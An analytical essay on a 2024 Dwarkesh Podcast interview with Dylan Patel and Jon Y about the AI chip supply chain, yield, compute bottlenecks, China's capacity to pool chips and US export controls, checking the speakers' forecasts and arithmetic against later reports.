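# Dylan Patel and Jon Y on chips, China and the limits of AI scaling

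## The October 2024 conversation and how AI chips are made

On 2 October 2024 the Dwarkesh Podcast, an interview series on AI, science and history, published a two-hour conversation about the semiconductor industry. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, interviewed Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, and Jon Y, who runs Asianometry, a YouTube channel on semiconductors and Asian business history. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months, so the supply of chips limits the size of model that any company or country can train. They mostly discussed who gets the chips and how fast the supply can grow.

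SemiAnalysis tracks how many chips each company makes per quarter, which parts go into the servers, and where data centers are being built. In 2024 it had 14 employees, including former staff of Microsoft and of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. Patel said that almost every hyperscaler (the largest cloud companies) bought its data, as did many chip firms and investors. When he returned to the podcast in March 2026 for *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, he said 40% of revenue came from hedge funds. So he has numbers that few outsiders can match or check, and his business does better when customers think AI hardware matters. Jon Y comes to the industry more as a historian. He started his channel in 2017, writes two videos a week, and said on the episode that he is not an expert.

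Patel's boldest claim was that China could match any single American lab in 2025 or 2026 if the government committed the country's AI chips to one project. He thought the US export rules were backwards because they let China buy machines that could make better chips than the ones American firms may sell there. He expected the largest American cluster (a set of chips networked to work on one job) to grow from 100,000 chips in 2024 to the equivalent of a million by the end of 2025. By 2028 or 2029, he said, a single model could use 1e30 (10 to the power 30) arithmetic operations. Jon Y mostly accepted the engineering but doubted the finances. The show notes to Dwarkesh Patel's episode, *How the semiconductor industry actually works*, forecast over $1 trillion of data center construction by the end of the decade.

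### From design to cluster

The first step in making an AI chip is design, usually done by a company that owns no factory. Nvidia leads this step, followed by AMD, Google and Amazon. Nvidia's product is the GPU, or graphics processing unit, a chip that does many multiplications at once. A GPU of the Blackwell generation, new in 2024, has more than 200 billion transistors under about 15 layers of metal wiring. Engineers need specialist software to lay out a chip that size, and most of it comes from Synopsys and Cadence. Patel saw a lot of room for improvement in design. Most of the power used by an H100, Blackwell's predecessor, goes into moving data rather than arithmetic, and he estimated that better architecture could bring a hundredfold gain. When the host asked over what period, Patel gave no date.

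The design then goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' chips. For the most advanced AI chips, that is nearly always TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. Samsung and Intel trail it, and China's SMIC trails them. The factory, or fab, starts with a bare disc of silicon called a wafer. It deposits a thin film, prints a pattern, etches away material along the pattern, cleans the wafer, and repeats the cycle, for thousands of steps in total, before cutting the wafer into separate chips, or dies. Each generation of this process is called a node and is named in nanometers (7nm, 5nm, 3nm), with smaller numbers for newer processes.

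Lithography is the printing step. The fab coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes under light, and projects the pattern of a stencil-like mask onto it. A 3nm wafer goes through about 70 of these exposures, by Patel's count. About 20 need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the rest use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, an older technology. Only ASML sells EUV machines. Inside one, a laser hits each falling droplet of tin three times, making it give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Mirrors from the German firm Zeiss steer the light. The mask and the wafer ride on two stages that accelerate in opposite directions at around nine times gravity, and each layer has to land within about 3 nanometers of the one below. An EUV machine costs $300–400 million and ships in pieces on several planes. Other firms, notably Applied Materials and Lam Research, supply the deposition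 and etching tools.

A fast processor also needs fast memory. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies that sits right beside the processor, and three companies make it: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. One HBM4 stack transfers 2,048 bits at a time, about 10 billion times a second, or roughly 2.5 terabytes a second. When the host suggested using ordinary DDR5 memory instead, Patel calculated that it would transfer 64 to 128 gigabytes a second along the same stretch of chip edge.

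Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and the memory stacks in one unit. TSMC calls its version CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). Cloud companies and AI labs then wire the finished units into clusters, where data moves more slowly over longer distances. By Patel's rough figures, data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, around one terabyte a second between chips in the same rack, and about 100 gigabytes a second between racks. Eight GPUs share the fast connection in an H100 server, compared with 72 in the Blackwell rack.

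### Why each layer has so few suppliers

Every layer of this chain, down to the chemicals, has between one and three serious competitors. The most contested market Patel could think of splits 70%, 25% and 5%. In the 1960s and 1970s, by contrast, chip companies built their own equipment. Jon Y said that engineers who thought they could do one part better left, founded a firm to do it, and sold the result back to their old employer. Companies that bought from these specialists got better tools than companies that built their own, and pulled ahead.

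Manufacturing split from design later, for a different reason. According to *My takes on Dwarkesh's chip questions*, a blog reply to the episode, TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, had seen designers at his earlier employers who wanted to start companies but could not raise the money for a fab. TSMC offered to make their chips. This allowed more design firms to start, including Nvidia in 1993, and their orders paid for more and better factories.

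Other Asian countries copied the idea, and foundries opened in Malaysia, Singapore and Japan. Most of them then fell behind the leading edge, because each new node cost more than the last and a foundry needed more customers to pay for it. Jon Y was making an economic point rather than a technical one when he said that the 2nm node, N2, "should not exist" without the concentrated spending of about five buyers. He meant that the market for 2nm had shrunk to a handful of companies, and that it would disappear at some later node, when no group of customers could cover the cost.

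Patel agreed, and added that phone makers had less and less reason to pay for newer nodes. Apple bought most of TSMC's early output at each node, but it moved only half its iPhones to 3nm when that node arrived. Going from 5nm to 3nm saves only about 20% of the power per transistor, and memory cells on the chip do not shrink at all. AI chips gain more from the same step, because a denser chip can do more work before it has to fetch data from outside. Orders since then fit his argument. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimated that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. That estimate comes from a model by SemiAnalysis, Patel's own firm, so it is not an independent check on him, but the trade press describes a similar concentration. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) cited supply-chain sources who said that Nvidia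 and Apple dominate TSMC's advanced capacity.

Entering the chip industry takes unwritten knowledge as well as money. A process engineer may spend a career on how one acid etches one material at different pressures and temperatures, and much of the resulting expertise is intuition that nobody has written down. Jon Y compared the trade to masters and apprentices. He said the United States lost parts of it because apprentices stopped coming, while Taiwanese universities such as National Tsing Hua kept training them. The speakers' best evidence for the importance of this knowledge is the career of Liang Mong Song, a senior TSMC researcher who left for Samsung and took colleagues with him. Samsung then overtook TSMC for a time. After TSMC sued him, he went to SMIC, which then caught up quickly. Stolen documents seem to convey less of this knowledge. Patel believes that China has had ASML's files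 for years and still finds the company's machine very hard to build.

Chipmaking doesn't depend only on craft knowledge, though. *My takes on Dwarkesh's chip questions* points out that the industry has long published a formal roadmap in which experts from many firms set out what tools each coming generation will need and when. Companies can coordinate on targets in public while keeping their recipes private.

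Patel expected that if Taiwan stopped shipping chips, the stock market would crash on the first day and production of new cars would stop within about six months. He based this on his estimate that Taiwan makes 80% of the world's 28nm chips, the cheap kind used in cars and displays, and nearly all the advanced ones. In the March 2026 episode he added that losing Taiwan's chips would cut the number available for new AI data centers at the end of the decade by at least 90%.

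### The arithmetic of yield

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. When the host asked why Huawei's yields were bad, Jon Y answered that with a thousand steps, even a success rate of 98–99% at each would still leave a 40% yield. The numbers are far off. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the yield after *n* steps is *p* to the power *n*. At 99% per step, a thousand steps leave 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, which is one good die in 23,000. A yield of 40% needs about 99.91% at every step. (At 99% per step, yield falls to 40% after about 91 steps.)

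Patel's follow-up, by contrast, understates the yield. He said that even "six sigma" quality leaves a terrible yield after 10,000 steps. In industry, six sigma usually means 3.4 defects per million, which would leave about 97% of the dies working after 10,000 steps.

The point about compounding remains strong. Over a thousand steps, raising the yield of each step from 99.91% to 99.95% lifts the overall yield from 40% to about 61%, so a difference in skill too small to notice at any one machine can determine whether a factory makes money.

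Yield also depends on the size of the die, which is one reason AI chips are harder to make than phone chips. In the simplest textbook model, yield equals e^(−*AD*), where *A* is the area of the die and *D* is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. The largest die that a lithography machine can print in one exposure measures 26 by 33 millimeters, or 8.6 square centimeters. With one fatal defect per 10 square centimeters, about 42% of dies that size would work, compared with 90% of one-square-centimeter dies. Designers salvage some of the damaged dies by switching off the faulty parts.

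### From chips to training runs

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, or FLOP. One formula connects that total to the hardware:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Peak FLOP/s is the speed a chip would reach if it were never idle. Utilization is the fraction of that speed a training run achieves. *My takes on Dwarkesh's chip questions* puts it at roughly 40% for an H100. At 40% utilization, a cluster of 100,000 H100s running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) performs about 3.4e26 operations (100,000 × 9.9e14 × 0.4 × 8.64e6).

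The table applies the same assumptions to four chips. Speeds are nominal peaks for 16-bit numbers, in teraFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second). They exclude the "sparsity" shortcut that doubles the figure in some advertising.

| Chip | Maker | Peak speed (teraFLOP/s) | FLOP from 100,000 chips in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Nvidia | about 990 | 3.4e26 |
| H20 | Nvidia, for sale in China | about 148 | 5.1e25 |
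| Ascend 910B | Huawei | about 400 (Patel) | 1.4e26 |
| GB200, per GPU | Nvidia | about 2,500 | 8.6e26 |

The Ascend number is the least certain, because it is a spoken estimate that Patel hedged with "or so". The assumption that Huawei's chips reach the same utilization as Nvidia's is also generous. Patel later mentioned only 1,000 or 2,000 teraFLOP/s for Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200.

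A second method estimates the computing from the model instead of the machines, by multiplying six operations by the number of active parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. Patel called this "really dumb" because it leaves out the computing that labs spend on generating and checking synthetic data and on training after the first pass through the text. The hardware formula counts all of that, as long as someone knows which chips were used.

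Peak speed is also a poor measure of how well a chip runs a trained model. Patel says that when certain large models must respond quickly, a Blackwell system can be about 20 times as fast as one from the H100's generation, although its raw arithmetic is only two or three times as fast. Faster links between chips account for much of the difference. The H20, which looks weak in the table, has a lot of memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed, so it is better suited to running models than to training them.

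### Which step limits supply

Patel said in 2024 that when an industry clears one bottleneck, the next is "only 10% higher." In 2023 the shortage was in CoWoS packaging, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) came next. He expected data centers and their electrical equipment to be the bottleneck in 2025 and 2026, and fabs to become the limit in 2026–27. But he also said in the same conversation that TSMC was "definitely there" for 2025 and 2026.

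His dates proved more accurate than his reassurance. By March 2026 Chiam and colleagues were calling TSMC's 3nm wafers one of the biggest constraints on AI, if not the biggest. TSMC's capital spending had not passed its previous peak until 2025, three years into the boom, and the company had run out of clean rooms, the dust-free halls where the machines stand. A new fab takes two to three years to build. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, acknowledged in June that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). He told shareholders that catching up would take a long time (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’*).

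We can roughly estimate this limit in gigawatts (billions of watts), the unit builders use to measure data centers. Patel's gigawatts refer to power reaching the servers. One gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, takes about 55,000 3nm wafers, 6,000 5nm wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. Sohail (2026), in *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers*, put TSMC's 3nm output at up to 175,000 wafers a month, or 2.1 million a year. If all of them went into Rubin systems, they would supply 38 gigawatts a year. AI's 60% share would supply about 23.

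Memory is almost as scarce. HBM needs roughly three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, and the ratio is rising toward four. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs, so Patel expects no meaningful new ones before late 2027 or 2028. If phone makers gave up a quarter of their 3nm wafers in 2026, TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, Chiam and colleagues calculated, but each would still need memory and packaging. They described CoWoS packaging as "tight but easing", partly because TSMC has no reason to package more chips than it can make. Six months later, Chen still listed it as in short supply, along with 3nm and 2nm wafers.

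Patel expected ASML to become the limit in 2028–29. The 55,000 3nm wafers for a gigawatt need 20 EUV passes each, or 1.1 million passes. The memory and 5nm wafers average five passes each and bring the total to about 2 million. A machine that exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 591,000 passes a year (75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours). A gigawatt therefore needs about 3.4 machines running for a year, which Patel rounds to three and a half. Those machines cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt of data center costs around $50 billion.

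By his count, chipmakers already had 250 to 300 machines, and ASML was making about 70 a year, rising to 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 by 2030. That gives about 700 machines at the end of the decade, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if none were used for phones and computers. This limit is high, about five times what all of TSMC's 3nm output could support in 2026. The labs would reach it only if their ambitions are real and are added together. OpenAI's Sam Altman alone has talked of a gigawatt a week.

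The ceiling could also rise. Patel said he had not counted improvements in the machines' speed, and a machine that ran twice as fast would double his estimate. A planned redesign that stacks memory cells vertically would need fewer EUV passes per bit, though he does not expect it before the end of the decade. The host proposed going back to 7nm chips, which fabs can make without EUV. Patel said this might happen if computing power became valuable enough, but he thought the older chips would perform far worse than their raw speed suggests.

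ASML's plans already exceed his forecast. The company had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). If that applied evenly to EUV machines, output would rise from 70 a year to about 118 in 2028, more than Patel had forecast for 2030. But ASML warned in October 2026 that it would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, according to *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (Euronews, 2026), and it is looking into a further expansion, according to *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026). Patel seems to have been right about where the pressure would end up but too pessimistic about how much ASML would expand. For now, clean rooms and memory fabs are still the tighter limit.

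## Could China gather enough computing power to match an American lab?

The host began the October 2024 conversation by asking what Xi Jinping should do if he were "scaling-pilled," slang for being convinced that more computing power reliably gives better AI. Jon Y said he would turn to espionage, pressing Chinese nationals abroad for recipes and lists of suppliers. Patel said Xi would have to centralize, giving one project the use of the country's AI chips.

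Patel argued that if the Chinese government sent every chip to one site, that site could match any single American lab. The United States had far more chips in total, but they were split among OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and startups, and the largest clusters held about 100,000 GPUs. China still received more than a million Nvidia chips a year, mostly H20s, the weakened model that US rules allowed, and Huawei added several hundred thousand Ascends. Chinese firms spread these chips even more thinly than American firms did, and the best Chinese models seemed to come from a company with 10,000 to 16,000 GPUs. China could also build power plants and substations quickly.

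Patel thought China could gather enough computing power to match an American lab in 2025 and 2026 with foreign chips alone. When the host asked whether that meant a model trained with 1e27 operations by 2026, Patel agreed and added "a 1e28 model in the works." He said China might put more computing into one model than any American lab by 2028 or 2029, because he expected it to centralize before the West did. All of this depended on China becoming convinced of the value of scaling, and he thought it clearly wasn't yet.

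### How long the training runs would take

The table applies the formula from the previous section, with 40% utilization. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Days for 1e27 FLOP | Days for 1e28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | 290 | 2,900 |
| 1 million H20s | 150,000 | 195 | 1,950 |
| 600,000 Ascend 910Bs | 240,000 | 120 | 1,200 |
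| H20s and Ascends together | 390,000 | 75 | 750 |

The forecast of a 1e27 model was therefore reasonable on paper. China's 2024 chips, if pooled, would also have had more computing power than the largest single site had even in June 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the largest site had the computing power of 100,000 H100s in September 2024, 200,000 in February 2025 and 300,000 that June.

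The 1e28 forecast looks much weaker. Both sets of chips together would need two years to reach 1e28. A million H20s alone would need more than five, although Patel had said that foreign chips would be enough. A second year's shipments would shorten the time needed, but the US government banned H20 sales in 2025 before agreeing to license them again.

Even the 75-day figure assumes that 1.6 million chips of two unrelated designs work together as well as those in a normal cluster. Nvidia and Huawei chips run different software, so engineers would probably train on one kind and use the other to generate data or serve users. Chips also sit idle while they wait for data from one another, which gets worse as a cluster grows, and in a cluster this large some part is always broken. If utilization fell to 20%, the Ascends would take 240 days instead of 120.

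Software was a serious problem for Huawei. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Epoch's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. Huawei is stronger in networking. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascends over fast links, compared with 72 GPUs in Nvidia's rack, and a system due in late 2026 will join 8,192. In the larger system, though, data moving between distant chips must share links that may be congested.

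Finally, Patel had heard that Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu were already dividing up the Ascends. To pool the chips, the government would have had to take computing power away from the companies building Chinese AI products.

### How many chips China could make itself

Patel began his estimate of domestic supply with SMIC's Shanghai factory, which had 45 to 50 advanced DUV lithography machines, enough for up to 60,000 7nm wafers a month. Because the factory also made 14nm chips, he estimated its actual 7nm capacity at 25,000 to 35,000 wafers. He assumed each wafer would yield 50 to 80 working Ascend dies, or 1.25 million to 2.8 million a month in total. Most of the wafers were going into Huawei phones, but the government could in principle redirect them.

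The number of dies per wafer seems too high. Epoch AI puts each die in the later Ascend 910C at about 665 square millimeters, and only about 80 dies of that size fit on a standard 300-millimeter wafer. Fifty working dies per wafer would mean a yield above 60%, and 80 would mean that nearly every die worked, but Patel himself said the yields were bad. Huawei has since cut the die to about 400 square millimeters, probably to get more working chips from each wafer.

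Output was far below what those wafers could have supplied. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) counted 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024 and expected 805,000 in 2025. On the podcast, Patel had said 600,000 and "more than a million." Of the chips expected in 2025, 653,000 were 910Cs, which contain two dies each, so the year's shipments would need about 1.46 million dies. By Patel's lowest estimate, SMIC could have made that many in five weeks.

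TSMC had made more than 2.9 million of the dies for companies that it did not know were acting for Huawei. That is more dies than went into all the Ascends shipped in 2024 and 2025. Huawei depended heavily on a foreign factory for both years' chips, although Patel had presented the Ascends as China's domestic supply, separate from its foreign chips.

As SMIC expanded, the shortage became one of HBM. Patel and colleagues estimated SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They thought 20,000 a month would be plenty for Ascend chips. But an Ascend 910C needs about eight stacks of HBM, and China had been relying on a stockpile of 13 million foreign stacks, 7 million of which Samsung shipped in the month before US controls took effect. The Chinese memory maker CXMT would produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough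 for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. They predicted that Ascend output would fall without smuggling.

Output instead rose from 800,000 chips to 1.5 million in 2026, according to an estimate Epoch AI made that September. Huawei had fitted about 750,000 of them with slower memory that is easier to get, which makes them better suited to reading prompts than to writing answers. Another 430,000 use leftover foreign HBM or HBM smuggled in during 2025, and 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. That leaves about 240,000 with Chinese HBM, very close to the number Patel and colleagues had predicted. But they had dismissed the slower memory as unsuitable for leading models and did not expect Huawei to use so much of it.

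The 1.5 million chips are worth about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. Even this estimate may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei raised the price of its newest HBM chip, the Ascend 950DT, by 20–50% in two months, according to *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026). It has also told some customers to find their own HBM (Stan, *HBM smuggling*, 2026).

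### A gigawatt in six months, out of sight

The pooled chips, equivalent to 390,000 H100s, would need about 0.8 gigawatts for the servers alone, at the ratio of power to computing in Huawei's newest large data center. Patel thought China could build a gigawatt site in six months, perhaps near the Three Gorges Dam, where Bitcoin miners had once used an estimated 10 gigawatts. He also doubted that outsiders would notice. A Chinese aluminum plant he mentioned draws more than 5 gigawatts, and the government could put a data center there and move the aluminum production elsewhere.

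Other observers agree about China's power supply. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rank China first in energy but find the G7 countries and their partners dominant in chips and cloud computing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company wants to sell more chips in China, has also praised the speed of construction there (TechRadar, *'They can build a hospital in a weekend'*).

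Actual data centers have gone up more slowly. The best-documented case is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows through satellite images. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023. The first building was running by June 2025, and by August 2026 the campus had 170 megawatts of power for its servers. Each building takes about two years. The largest data centers Epoch AI tracks worldwide go from empty land to operation in under two years, so Horinger shows no Chinese advantage in speed.

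But Horinger is an ordinary commercial project, so it doesn't show how fast China would build in an emergency. Huawei also had little reason to finish buildings before it had chips to put in them. Chip supply limits DeepSeek too. It plans a site of about a gigawatt at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, which could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. TechNode (2026) reported that the schedule for installing the chips depends on how many Huawei can make.

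Patel's point about secrecy is harder to dismiss. Epoch AI's analysts used the cooling towers, the blur of moving fans and the cars parked outside to tell that the Horinger buildings were running. But they knew where to look because officials had held a ceremony to start construction. Epoch AI's satellite project covers 86 sites with 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to its *AI data centers*. Globaia's *The Build-out* points out that only three of those sites are in China, because open sources contain too little information about other Chinese sites. A converted aluminum plant would need new cooling equipment, which an analyst might spot, but only after choosing to examine that plant. The chips would be harder to hide, because if a secret project took a million H20s, Alibaba and ByteDance would have far fewer than they had ordered.

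### Would one big project do better?

Jon Y doubted that centralization would help even if China had the chips. He said one enormous cluster would attract sabotage, such as a computer worm that switches off GPUs during a training run. Patel replied that the operators could disconnect the cluster from outside networks. That would help, but the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection.

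Jon Y also worried that the government might put "an idiot bureaucrat" in charge, and that this person's political concerns would become a single point of failure for the whole country. Patel did not really dispute this. He had already asked whether centralization would crush companies such as DeepSeek, which was doing excellent work without obvious government support. He said a single project gains from scale but loses the experiments that rival teams would have run. Computing power and efficiency multiply, so if competition among labs would have made training twice as efficient, a pooled project needs twice the computing power to get the same result.

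This worry gained some support over the next two years. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, from the summer of 2026, Patel said that Chinese models were not far behind American ones considering how little computing power Chinese labs had. Those labs were still competing with one another.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, raised a more basic doubt in November 2024, when he saw little sign that China was racing at all. In *The State of Chinese AI*, he guessed that mainland China had hundreds of thousands of H100s, but in scattered lots, some of a dozen and some of a thousand. He argued that the US chip embargo worked because it kept any one company from assembling a large, reliable cluster and running it for months. Patel agreed that the chips were scattered, but he thought a government order could bring them together. Gwern saw nobody who wanted to do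 that. In his view, Chinese companies were copying proven Western products, customers would not pay much for AI, and founders risked personal ruin if a startup failed, so lifting the sanctions would not change much.

He called this an "extreme bear case" and admitted that he did not fully believe it, but he gave readers three tests. The tests were where the research result that everyone was rushing to imitate had come from after six months, whether the world's best AI data center was in China after 12 months, and whether readers were using a Chinese model for their hardest work after 18 months because it was clearly better.

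He did badly on the first. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, and researchers around the world hurried to reproduce it, although R1 followed OpenAI's o1. He was right about the data center. He was also right about the third. In March 2026, Patel said that the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI had pulled further ahead of the Chinese ones. Demand has also stayed weak. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

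### What China had by late 2026

Beijing does not appear to have pooled the country's chips. It has moved toward a national network, although the available accounts come from vendors. Introl's *China Activates 1,243-Mile AI Computing Network* describes a state research network that has linked distant data centers since December 2025. Enki AI's *China AI Data Center Expansion* reports a June 2026 plan to spend 2 trillion yuan, about $295 billion, over five years on data centers that use at least 80% domestic hardware. Neither scheme assigns the chips to one project. Alibaba and Huawei have their own sites, and DeepSeek is building one.

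Horinger, the largest Chinese AI site with a good public estimate of its computing power, has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028 and think it serves many different users. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei may have more chips, an estimated 213,000 H20s in January 2026 according to Globaia, but these equal only about 32,000 H100s. DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at its new site, equal to about 80,000 H100s, and plans to use them to run models rather than train them.

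The largest Chinese training cluster on public record belongs to Meituan, a delivery company, which says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. Meituan's claim doesn't include a FLOP figure, but at the speed of Ascend 910Bs and 40% utilization, the cluster would perform about 7e25 operations in 100 days. Chips twice as fast would reach 1.4e26, a seventh of the 1e27 that Patel thought possible by 2026. There is no public evidence of a Chinese run of 1e27 operations.

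China's share of the world's computing power has shrunk, though each estimate measures something different. Patel says China was adding 30–35% of new capacity in 2022. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put China's share of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers at 15%. By the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power in leading AI chips, not counting smuggled ones, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* included smuggled chips and those that Chinese firms rent abroad, and estimated the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world's. The estimate's range runs from 1.8 million to 4.8 million, but a second ChinaTalk estimate, which started from demand, produced almost the same number.

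Chinese companies owned about five percent of the world total, or about a million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025, an average of no more than about 1.3 million each. If Beijing had pooled everything that Chinese companies owned, it would have had roughly as much as one of these labs. The chips they rented would have put it ahead, but those were in foreign data centers, where Beijing could not seize them. Patel's original claim about 2025 was therefore roughly right as a claim about what China could have done.

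In 2026 it no longer seemed that China could gather enough computing power to match an American lab. In the summer episode Patel expected the world to add 30 gigawatts of AI capacity that year, with less than a tenth of it in China. OpenAI alone was growing from 2 gigawatts to more than 5, with better chips, so it was adding about as much as all of China or more. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had significantly more capacity than most leading Chinese labs, which he said had 100 to 200 megawatts each. That is still enough power for one large training run, since Anthropic's runs used less than 200 megawatts, but the labs have much less left over for research and for serving customers.

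Patel had also given up his forecast for 2028–29. He now expected China to have at most 30 gigawatts in 2028, out of more than 200 worldwide. Chinese factories would add 5 to 10 gigawatts of that during 2028. In 2029 the country might add 50 gigawatts, equivalent to perhaps 20 gigawatts of American chips. When the host concluded that the leading American lab in 2028 might have more computing power than all of China in 2029, Patel agreed, provided nothing slowed the American labs down.

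Epoch AI is more pessimistic than Patel about Chinese factories. It estimates that Huawei would make only about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone. Those would draw 2 to 4 gigawatts at the ratios Epoch AI uses for Horinger. The two forecasts are not entirely comparable, because Patel's covers every Chinese chipmaker. They are also not fully independent, because Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's wafers from Patel's firm. Both show Chinese production rising steeply toward 2030, and Patel thinks China could still overtake the West in making chips if AI takes longer to become very capable than most guests on the podcast expect.

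## Export controls: restricting chips or the machines that make them

The host of the October 2024 conversation concluded that the United States could hold back Chinese AI only through chips, since China could find the power and the buildings. Patel said export controls can target finished chips, the machines that make them, and advanced packaging. He thought the US government controlled chips fairly well, equipment badly, and packaging hardly at all.

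The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export controls. It released the first broad set, on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, on 7 October 2022, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia responded with the H800, which stayed within the limits and was about as useful as the banned chips. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, said in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that the US lost a year by mistakenly setting limits that allowed the H800, until BIS tightened them in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20.

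Patel called the chip controls effective, referring to the tightened limits. Some GPUs still reached China through Singapore and Malaysia, but he thought smugglers could move only a small number. He was less optimistic about packaging. He said the largest advanced packaging company had just moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to Singapore, and most of its competitors were also in places where the US could not sanction them.

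Three months later, on 16 January 2025, BIS published a rule that makes foundries and packaging companies presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip. They can overcome the presumption if, for example, an approved designer ordered the chip (BIS, 2026). The rule addresses the trick that got Huawei its dies from TSMC. It doesn't stop Chinese companies from packaging chips in China, so Patel was too pessimistic only about packagers outside China.

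### Machines for old chips and new ones

Patel said that China had recently accounted for about 48% of ASML's revenue and 45% of Applied Materials', which he took as evidence that the equipment controls were failing. He cited no company filings. Even if both figures are right, they don't show how far the controls failed, because the rules allowed sales of machines for older processes, and buyers who expect tighter rules stock up early. Judging the controls requires knowing how many of the machines went on to make advanced chips.

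Patel's example was SMIC, China's leading foundry. He said the US had sanctioned "a specific spot rather than the entire company," meaning its Shanghai site. SMIC could therefore import dozens of machines for Beijing, say they were for 28nm chips, and use them to build 7nm and 5nm production lines. He offered no documents to prove this, but fabs can make 7nm chips with DUV machines, so officials can't tell from the machine alone what a factory will make. His firm later estimated that SMIC's advanced output kept growing, which would be hard to explain if the equipment controls had worked well.

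He also distrusted the way officials decided which machines to restrict. A Commerce Department lawyer who wants to know where to set the limit on lithography has to ask ASML, because it understands the machines. Jon Y added that ASML would be thinking about which rule would cost it the most money.

On 2 December 2024, two months after the conversation, BIS widened the equipment controls in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The package added 140 organizations to the list of restricted buyers (Friedman and O'Casey, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2024). It still allowed limited exports to less advanced factories under strict conditions (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). BIS had lengthened the list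 but kept the approach that Patel criticized. In April 2026, the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) made much the same complaint, calling the controls "a patchwork of entity-based restrictions" that China evades through front companies.

### Should China be able to buy better chips than it can make?

Patel's main objection was that the US had the restrictions in the wrong order. He took the ultimate aim to be that China should not have better AI than the United States. That requires limiting China's chips. But if China can't buy a decent chip, it has every reason to make one. So the US should let it buy chips that are better than its own and worse than the best American ones:

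best Chinese-made chip < best chip sold to China < best American chip

The US government can keep the chips that companies may legally sell to China better than the chips China can make, either by allowing sales of better chips or by restricting equipment until Chinese factories fall behind. But Patel said that in 2024 China could import machines good enough to make better chips than any Nvidia, AMD or Intel could legally sell there.

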